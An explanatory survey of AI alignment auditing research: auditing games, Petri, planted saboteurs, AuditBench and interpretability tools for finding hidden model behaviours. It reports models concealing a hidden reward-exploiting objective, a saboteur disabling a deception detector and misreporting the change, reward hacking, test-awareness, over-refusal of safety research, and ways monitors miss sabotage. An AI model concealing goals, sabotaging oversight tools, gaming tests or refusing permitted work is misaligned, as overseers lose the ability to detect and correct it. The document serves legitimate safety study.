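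Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its quirks. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and examined features with similar directions. One of these led the team to 44 training examples in which the researchers had forgotten to delete the model's private notes. The team used this discovery to draw out more quirks, put them all in one prompt, and found that the reward-model feature was among the most active features.

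Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team began the answer with a tag for a hidden scratchpad and the words "I should remember not to mention". Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms for the data. But the team found the documents slightly sooner by searching for Carlos Mendoza, an invented name that the model used too often.

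Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but it couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each quirk into the model separately. With access to the training data, the team could have seen that some quirks never appeared in it.

These times are a poor basis for comparing methods. Marks and colleagues planned only one team with SAEs, but one member, in New York, found the documents before most of the California members were awake. The researchers then split the team into those who had seen the solution and those who hadn't. Team 1's 90 minutes is therefore the best individual result from a larger group.

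The researchers also found that Team 1 did not need SAEs. Semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the same documents when given the same sentence. SAEs had an advantage when the auditor knew less about what to look for. A semantic search using an omelette recipe with chocolate returned only more recipes. But while the model was writing that recipe, features for reward-model bias were active alongside those for cooking. Anthropic switched the bias features on and off and confirmed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

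Access to the training data made the game much easier, but a real model's training data is unlikely to include documents that describe its flaw. Auditing without the data was still possible in principle, because the model could list all 52 biases when asked directly about the Oxford study. In later experiments by researchers who knew the answer, the model also revealed its objective when it had to write both sides of a conversation. It had learned to conceal it only in the assistant's role, and in the user's role it eventually wrote a question about the central part of its own behaviour.

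### Anthropic's three agents

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can rerun an agent from the same starting point as often as they like, so they can measure its success rate. Anthropic built three auditing agents in 2025, each for a different part of an audit.

To look for a hidden objective, the investigator can chat with the target model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, using interpretability tools, it hypothesized that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this. The 13% success rate given earlier for single runs comes from the reward-model game.

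The agent tends to fix on early hypotheses, and in this game it can keep finding examples that seem to support a wrong one because the target has dozens of strange habits. Two of the human teams also lost time on a false lead, the model's belief that the year was 2025. It was a side effect of the invented documents, many of which were set in that year.

Even the 42% that Anthropic reached by pooling many parallel runs in an outer loop looks disappointing at first sight. If n runs are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

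$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^n ,$$

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten.

But the formula gives only the chance that at least one report is correct, and the outer loop still has to identify that report. Suppose one of ten reports attributes the model's behavior to reward-model biases, while the others attribute it to odd recipes, a taste for trivia or a secret code in the numbers the model often quotes. All ten may be worded confidently. The researchers can pick out the right one because they planted the objective, but the outer loop has to compare how much each theory explains and run further tests, and it may still choose wrongly. Pooling can also help in a way the formula doesn't include, because clues from several failed runs may together point to the cause. The 42% reflects both effects. In a real audit, a person reading the reports would also have to identify the correct one without knowing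 the objective in advance.

Another agent builds behavioural evaluations. A researcher names a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the agent designs a test for it, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results. Anthropic checked whether each test could distinguish a model with a planted behaviour from one without it. The tests did so in 88% of runs, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This agent's task is easier than the investigator's because it doesn't have to discover what is wrong with the target.

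The third agent, a red-teamer, runs hundreds of short exploratory investigations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to read, which shifted part of the human work from asking questions to checking answers. Anthropic had already used it on Claude 4, where its findings included a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss".

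All three scores come from planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, partly to compare the tools such agents use.

### How Petri runs an audit

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for broad red-teaming. The researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a few sentences describing a situation to test. In one example, the auditor model plays a partner at a wealth management firm who asks an AI adviser for portfolio recommendations. The adviser learns from the client files that an update the next day will make it favour risky investments, which earn the firm higher fees. The scenario tests whether the adviser tries to protect its current goals.

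The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and plays the user. If the target opens a file or runs a command, the auditor makes up the result, so the firm and its files don't need to exist. The auditor can also prefill the target's answers, or rewind the conversation and try another approach.

A judge model then scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation. It must quote the relevant passages before writing its summary, which greatly reduces how many details it makes up. Researchers use the scores to decide which conversations to read.

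In the first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor, producing 555 conversations per target, and all five judged every conversation, for 2,775 scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. An average score means little by itself, because most of the seed instructions aren't designed to bring out any given behaviour, but it can help compare models that faced the same instructions.

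Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios, and either gave up after a single refusal or badgered the target until it complied. Anthropic ran one set of tests to see whether a target that discovered wrongdoing would report it to outsiders on its own initiative. The auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, so the test measured whether the target would follow a hint. Better instructions reduced these faults but didn't eliminate them.

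The targets' behaviour in these tests was also hard to interpret. Some targets tried to report companies for pouring clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic concluded that models respond partly to narrative patterns, so their behaviour in a dramatic scenario can be poor evidence of their judgement in ordinary work.

Petri is better at finding bad behaviour than at explaining it. When auditing the model that exploits reward-model biases, it might collect examples of strange recipes and badly named variables without connecting them, so somebody would still have to find the root cause.

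### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual audit would catch a model working against the company. This matters to Anthropic because Claude models help write its code, monitor other AI systems and develop their own successors.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. To make the three saboteurs, they instructed this model to sabotage company work, then trained it on its answers with the instruction removed. They also trained one of the three on invented documents describing its motives. The saboteurs were overt, meaning nobody had trained them to evade an audit. The other two models in the test had no sabotage training.

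One saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. It emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so that the program would no longer detect anything, and reported that it had simplified the detector.

Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar part in the company's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, and his confidence levels make luck even less likely, but this was one game with one experienced auditor.

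The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, the agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them. Suppose 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 2. The average is

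$$\frac{20 \times 9 + 1980 \times 2}{2000} = 2.07 ,$$

barely above the 2.00 of a model that sabotages nothing. Bowman caught the other saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. As with the pooled investigators, the right answer was there but the automated system failed to bring it to the top.

The benign models made this harder because they behaved erratically and scored much higher for misconduct than the released Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well as that model, average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. In other respects the test was easy. The saboteurs also damaged some coding projects unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them, and they sometimes stated their intentions outright, possibly because of how the researchers had trained them.

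A model that sabotaged its work only slightly would be much harder to catch, since each mistake could be unintentional. An auditor might have to compare the model's average performance over many tasks with the performance it is capable of. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do this effectively.

### Audits in system cards

Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the company's method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions, two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A judge scores the sessions on roughly 30 dimensions. The investigator can play users and invent tool results. It can also have the target write in a role other than the assistant's, which was one of the ways to expose the reward-model organism.

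Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers autonomous follow-up investigations as well as the broad audit. For Mythos Preview, in April, Anthropic added an assessment before internal deployment, which makes sense if the worry is sabotage inside the company. The card also draws on other evidence, including reports from pilot users and monitoring of behaviour during training.

The cards use the audit mainly to compare one model with another. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on this measure. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. These comparisons are more meaningful than the raw scores, but they assume the audit is equally good at exposing both models' faults.

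Outside Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute used a modified version of Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage by any of them. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with particular research tasks, sometimes citing concerns about being involved in their own training.

### Targets that recognize a test

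A clean result is less reassuring if the target model can detect that it is being tested. When prompted, the models in UK AISI's study could still reliably distinguish alignment tests from ordinary use. The problem may be growing. In November 2026, outputs from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

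Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to make scenarios more believable. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages for anything implausible before it reaches the target, and can send it back to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the existing seed instructions to give the auditor more background, so that it had less to invent. On Claude models, the revised instructions alone reduced how often the target voiced suspicion by a median of 21.7% relative to the original rate, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%.

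These figures count only suspicion that the target puts into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with natural language autoencoders that a model's activations can suggest it has recognized a test even when it never mentions one. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce unspoken suspicion too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

An auditor can't remove every clue that the target is being tested. To find out whether a target would abuse secret information, the auditor has to give it some, which may look suspicious. The auditor can avoid other clues, such as clumsy tool results and unlikely users, but a subtler test can also be easier to miss. Petri 2.0 placed opportunities for misconduct among mundane details and introduced them later in the conversation, and some targets overlooked them. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but not necessarily because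 they had become more restrained.

Using resources from real deployments also makes audits harder to distinguish from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which raised the score on a measure of this difficulty from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Petri 3.0 takes this further with an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside the software of a real coding agent, such as Claude Code, so the target sees the system prompt and tools it would have in actual use. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor still makes up the results of most tool calls. A long project with invented files can easily contain inconsistencies. In May, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Meridian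 Labs, a non-profit, had taken over Petri's development. Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI developer.

### How the auditor's instructions change the result

The result of an audit can depend heavily on what the auditor has read, even when the target is the same. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test whether coding agents would obey harmful instructions, give in to a user who wants a bad code change, or reward hack, which here meant cheating on impossible coding tasks.

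Some auditors received only a description of the fault and the setting. Others could also browse a real codebase, or read transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a related benchmark. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers ran 20 audits for each combination, and three other models scored the audits from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking.

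| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same model, Grok 4.5, appeared either almost free of reward hacking or strongly inclined to it, depending on which auditor examined it and what that auditor had read. The transcripts given to the auditor explain little of this difference. They came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and when the researchers supplied only the abstract, they got most of the same increase in apparent reward hacking. The auditor had probably learned what kind of task invites cheating rather than anything about Grok 4.5 in particular.

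The effect of the codebase has at least two possible explanations. It may have tied the auditor to a scenario with fewer opportunities to cheat, which would mean the audit got worse. Or the targets may have cheated less because the work seemed more real, in which case the low scores are closer to how they behave in practice. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of reward hacking when they added real resources. Slater and colleagues reran that study's scenarios with their own judges and found that the codebases clearly lowered the scores for three of the four pairs, while the transcripts no longer had any effect.

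For the other two faults, the researchers found no consistent effect of either resource. The three judges agreed only moderately, and no human graded the conversations. When GPT-5.6 didn't have the codebase, its safeguards blocked many of the audits for harmful instructions, so the researchers left its results out of that comparison. A model with strong safeguards can be an unreliable auditor because the job requires it to set up misconduct.

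These results matter more for claims about how often a target misbehaves, or claims that it doesn't, than for claims that it can. One clear example shows that a target is capable of some misbehaviour, however the auditor came up with the scenario. But a low score may only mean that the auditor never found the right scenario, so there is good reason to try several auditor models and sets of instructions before relying on the score.

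### Which weights change during an audit

No model's weights change during a Petri audit. The target answers questions, and the auditor and judge read and write text. What the auditor discovers stays in its context or in the findings it passes to an outer loop. Petri doesn't need gradients or even access to the target's weights, since prefilling and rewinding change only the text that the target receives.

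Training takes place before the audit. Marks et al. and Treutlein et al. fine-tuned language models to create their targets, and the teams that used SAEs could train them in advance. An auditor that works only through conversation needs no SAE, so an agent that isn't allowed to train any network could complete this kind of audit, though it couldn't create the test models used to measure its skill. Some researchers train auditors with reinforcement learning, but none of the agents described here was trained to audit that way.

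## Which tools help an auditing agent

An auditing agent can learn a lot by talking to its target. SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs also let it examine the target's activations, but someone has to train them first. Four tests published in 2026 measured whether such tools improve the findings of an interpreter model whose weights stay fixed. The tools helped clearly in one test, helped with some targets in another, and made no reliable difference in the other two.

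### AuditBench compares twelve tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of teaching a behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. They taught the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the resulting models confessed on about 51% of test prompts if trained on documents and 9% if trained on conversations.

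To teach models concealment, the researchers collected confessions and had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They trained some models only on the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and others with KTO, which also penalized the original confessions. The KTO models were harder to expose and confessed on only 1% or 2% of prompts.

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5. In every set-up it can write a system prompt and chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the target's planted behaviour. A run succeeds if a judge model finds the behaviour among the guesses, which is generous because the other nine can be wrong. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

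With chat alone, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, raised this to 58.0%. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant, so its training to conceal things in that role may not apply. "Scaffolded" means a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, and software runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The tool requires no access to activations and no extra training.

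Activation oracles did best among the white-box tools. On models trained with documents and SFT, they beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped with some behaviours but made the agent worse at finding others.

The strongest example in favour of SAEs is a model that is sceptical of laws regulating AI. With chat alone, Haiku identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. An SAE raised that to 8, because it showed features for AI governance and regulation, which prompted Haiku to ask about AI policy. But an oracle raised it to 14, and scaffolded text completion to 15. The researchers had also tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, so all the tools may look better here than they would on a new target.

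The test also restricted how Haiku could use the white-box tools. The SAE, oracle and logit lens each returned a fixed report on 50 general prompts. Haiku couldn't choose other text to examine or ask the oracle its own questions. General prompts may show no sign of a behaviour that appears only in a particular situation. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, for example. When a scaffolded tool had the target write the user's messages, Haiku found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and Haiku then compared how the target treated people from different companies.

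### From evidence to a correct answer

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They tested each tool separately by giving its output to Haiku in a single prompt and asking for ten guesses. A judge that knew the planted behaviour also looked for evidence of it in the output. Some tools that did well on these tests didn't help the agent.

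The agent often hardly used its tool. When Haiku had text completion without the scaffolding, it never called the tool in two thirds of runs. The scaffolded version reliably exposed behaviours in document-trained models that Haiku found only about 15% of the time without the scaffolding. With prefilling, Haiku often began the target's answer with words the target would probably have chosen anyway, which defeats the purpose.

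A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. When Haiku had summaries of Petri audits of the same target, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering the target towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have. On models trained with documents and SFT, the Petri summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering by 11.

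Even a relevant clue may not lead an agent to the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. This feature is obviously evidence to a judge that knows the answer, but an agent that doesn't know it has to suspect cheating before it can see the connection.

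### The target's training changes the result

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, but only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO. On these harder models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested tools only on the easier models would be far too confident in them.

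The success of text completion may also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model that learned a behaviour from documents is likely to reproduce parts of those documents when it continues raw text. A flaw that arose by accident during reinforcement learning might not come from any such documents.

Mistakes in the training data can affect a benchmark too. In the first release of AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, so some targets answered a question and then wrote the user's reply. The researchers noticed this when they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. Before the correction, the success rate with chat alone was about 37%. Scaffolded black-box tools still performed best after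 the correction.

*How to train your model organism* found similar variation among models that reason about clinical cases. All three white-box tools in that study helped an agent find planted racial biases, but steering lowered the agent's recovery score by 0.21 for biases about age.

### NLAs and a motive the agent can't look up

The reward-model game, in which the target exploits biases described in invented documents it was trained on, is a harder test of whether a tool can reveal why a target behaves as it does. Anthropic had already tried SAEs on this target with its 2025 auditing agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed when the SAE had been trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out.

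This dependence weakens the case for SAEs in audits. An SAE trained on the revealing documents may mainly be a complicated way to search them. In a real audit, nobody knows which documents are revealing, and there may not be any.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a new SAE and an NLA on general text that excluded the invented documents. They gave various combinations of tools to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. The agent had to list the target's odd behaviours and explain their common cause. A report counted as a success if it established that the target had learned about the reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

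According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read NLA descriptions of the target's activations as it answered, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The SAE showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

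NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the pretraining texts, which contained the invented documents, NLAs did not help. These agents tended to search for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They even did better than the agents that could search all the data. Those agents mostly searched the data from later training because they expected the fault to come from there.

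An audit that fails more than 85% of the time is still far from dependable, and three features of the experiment may have made success easier:

- The NLA began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the documents.
- Earlier research on this target had shown which layer represents reward-model bias, and the researchers trained the NLA there. An NLA from a later layer named individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
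- The researchers changed the judge's instructions because the 2025 version gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. They graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the instructions until Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them, and then used the same instructions for every run. The change is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA supplies.

The NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped explain behaviours the agents had already noticed.

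### CHIVE and behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Would This Change Your Answer?* whether the same tools help explain ordinary mistakes and oddities. Their system, CHIVE, runs a target model on real user conversations, looks for unexpected answers, and has an agent edit the prompt to find out what causes them.

In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing this function:

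$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor \text{random} \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min} .$$

With max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names caused this kind of mistake, which Gemma made in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

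The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. A language model reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the test includes only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The correct answers come from running the target model on the edited prompts, though a language model classifies each response.

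Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table gives each predictor's AUROC (0.5 means guessing) on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
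| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result for Qwen3-8B. They also tried more tool calls and more token positions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. None of this helped.

The predictors did use what they read. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions showed no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that generate text from models that don't. Opus lowered its estimated probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25, and Gemma's recommendation stayed the same after the edit.

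In another case, the NLA misled Opus. A user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter.

These cases suggest why the gains and losses cancel. The NLA descriptions usually mention both what the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connect them. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, only 3 came with a description that explicitly stated the cause. With an NLA, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% when the edit had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% when it did.

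Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contributed to earlier investigations. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, such as Claude answering an English message in Russian, to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA pointed to was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. An investigator with several plausible guesses still needs evidence to choose between them.

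### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to each read one of its own conversations and predict whether a given edit would change its behaviour. They trained each model on roughly 40,000 claims with known answers.

Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits they hadn't seen. Training also helped with a different task, predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that it would. When the hint was the user's opinion about a personal dispute, the trained version predicted a change in 82% of cases where the hint had affected the answer and 9% where it hadn't.

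The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same was true with the roles reversed. On the held-out edits, the trained Qwen models also did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation. For this task, a more capable interpreter with fixed weights could make the predictions without anyone updating the target model.

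Predicting the effect of an edit has limited practical value because an auditor can make the edit and see what happens. Open-ended explanations would be more useful, but those from models trained to write them helped only weaker models predict behaviour. They misled stronger models because they confidently described effects that were often wrong.

### Pando and the value of gradients

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled how much the target reveals about itself, which the other tests did not. If a target honestly explains its decisions when asked, an agent with a white-box tool may succeed only because it also asked good questions.

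Researchers trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. In one scenario, the input describes an AI system's situation in ten fields, including the level of oversight and whether logging is on. The rule might depend on three of these fields. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on other fields.

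An interpreter, GPT-5.1, receives ten inputs, the target's decisions on them, and the output of one tool. It writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The interpreter isn't an agent here because it doesn't choose which inputs to test.

The simplest gradient method measures how sensitive the decision is to each field. If Δ is the target's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and $e_t$ is the vector that represents token t in the input, the importance of field f is

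$$g_f = \sum_{t \in f} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert .$$

Relevance patching (RelP) is a refinement that changes how the calculation passes back through the layers. Neither method updates any weights. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that the interpreter predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
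|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Target's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the target explained itself honestly, questioning it was the most effective method. When it gave no explanation or a false one, gradients added about 3 to 5 points, while tools that needed a trained dictionary or transcoder gave no reliable improvement.

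Gradients helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. On models without explanations, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict decisions, the interpreter also had to work out the thresholds, such as how high a risk had to be, and ten examples often weren't enough. An analysis of the tools' raw scores explains why their results differed. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most 2.3% for the SAE methods and the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the target used that field.

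Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the ten examples, V the target's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the target's decision on it. If Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^*(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} .$$

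I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for somebody who already has D, V and X. Suppose a tool supplies 0.02 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. The greatest possible gain is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02} = \sqrt{0.01} = 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. A tool that adds no information can't improve the best possible accuracy at all.

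The limit applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one, so it could gain from a tool that only points out something it could have inferred from the examples. A simple program shows that there was room for such a gain. It took a majority vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples, without looking inside the target. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, and the second score is practically the same as RelP's. But the program relied on the rule being a decision tree, which an auditor normally wouldn't know.

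Claude Code then spent about 25 hours and about $600 trying to improve the method, testing 78 variants. The best one beat RelP by only 1 or 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code tried SAE features, attention weights and other signals but found no substantially new source of information.

### Missing concepts and causes already in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the conflict between CHIVE and earlier audits to the difference between natural and planted behaviours. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a concept in a model's activations that is unrelated to the conversation, such as reward-model bias during a request for an omelette. A tool that lists the concepts present will expose it. Natural behaviours are caused by something in the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name, and the activations also represent much of the rest of the prompt.

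Pando's rules are planted too, yet SAEs and the logit lens didn't help. All ten fields appear in every input, so a list of the concepts present can't reveal which fields the target uses. Which tools help may therefore depend on whether the auditor is looking for a concept that is missing from the prompt or for the influence of something already in it. Gradients measure influence, which would explain why they worked in Pando. CHIVE didn't include them, so it is still unknown whether they help with natural behaviour.

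Unlike auditors, the predictors in CHIVE also couldn't edit the prompt or steer the target, since that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. In AuditBench, a vague clue about regulation was useful because Haiku could follow it up with questions. CHIVE also gave the predictor a specific hypothesis to judge, whereas the agents in the reward-model game had to think of one.

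The scores also measure different things. AuditBench accepts one correct guess in ten, while the NLA experiment requires the root cause but relies on a judge's reading of a report. CHIVE and Pando compare predictions with what the target actually did, so a persuasive but false explanation gets no credit. A tool could therefore do well in an audit by suggesting the right idea and still fail to predict behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite CHIVE to support the view that current tools such as activation oracles give interpretability agents no clear gains. That is true of CHIVE's task but too broad for audits, given the results with NLAs and with oracles on some AuditBench models.

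These differences don't explain all the results. The behaviours in AuditBench's hardest models were planted, and Haiku could question those models freely, yet hardly any tool helped. It is also unclear why steering should help reveal a bias about race but hinder the search for one about age. AuditBench doesn't include NLAs, so it can't show whether they would find more than scaffolded text completion, which takes far less compute.

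An agent that isn't allowed to train any network could use text completion and gradients, the most successful tools in AuditBench and Pando, because neither updates any weights. It could also use AuditBench's SAE, which other researchers had trained on the original Llama and released. The NLA experiment is harder to reproduce under this rule, because the researchers made a new NLA from the suspect model. The experiment doesn't show whether an NLA made from an earlier version of the model, without the flaw, would have revealed the same motive.

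## Training the interpreter or the target during an audit

Most auditors described so far had fixed weights. Some researchers instead train the interpreter to investigate better, or train a copy of the target to see what the training reveals. Both approaches can work, but few of the experiments include a strong comparison with a frozen model given similar effort, so it is often unclear whether the training was necessary.

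### A neuron describer trained on its best labels

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for the research lab Transluce. A frozen interpreter, GPT-4o-mini, first wrote 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict activations from a label, scored them. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write the highest-scoring labels. For the final database, they sampled 25 labels per neuron from the trained model and kept the best.

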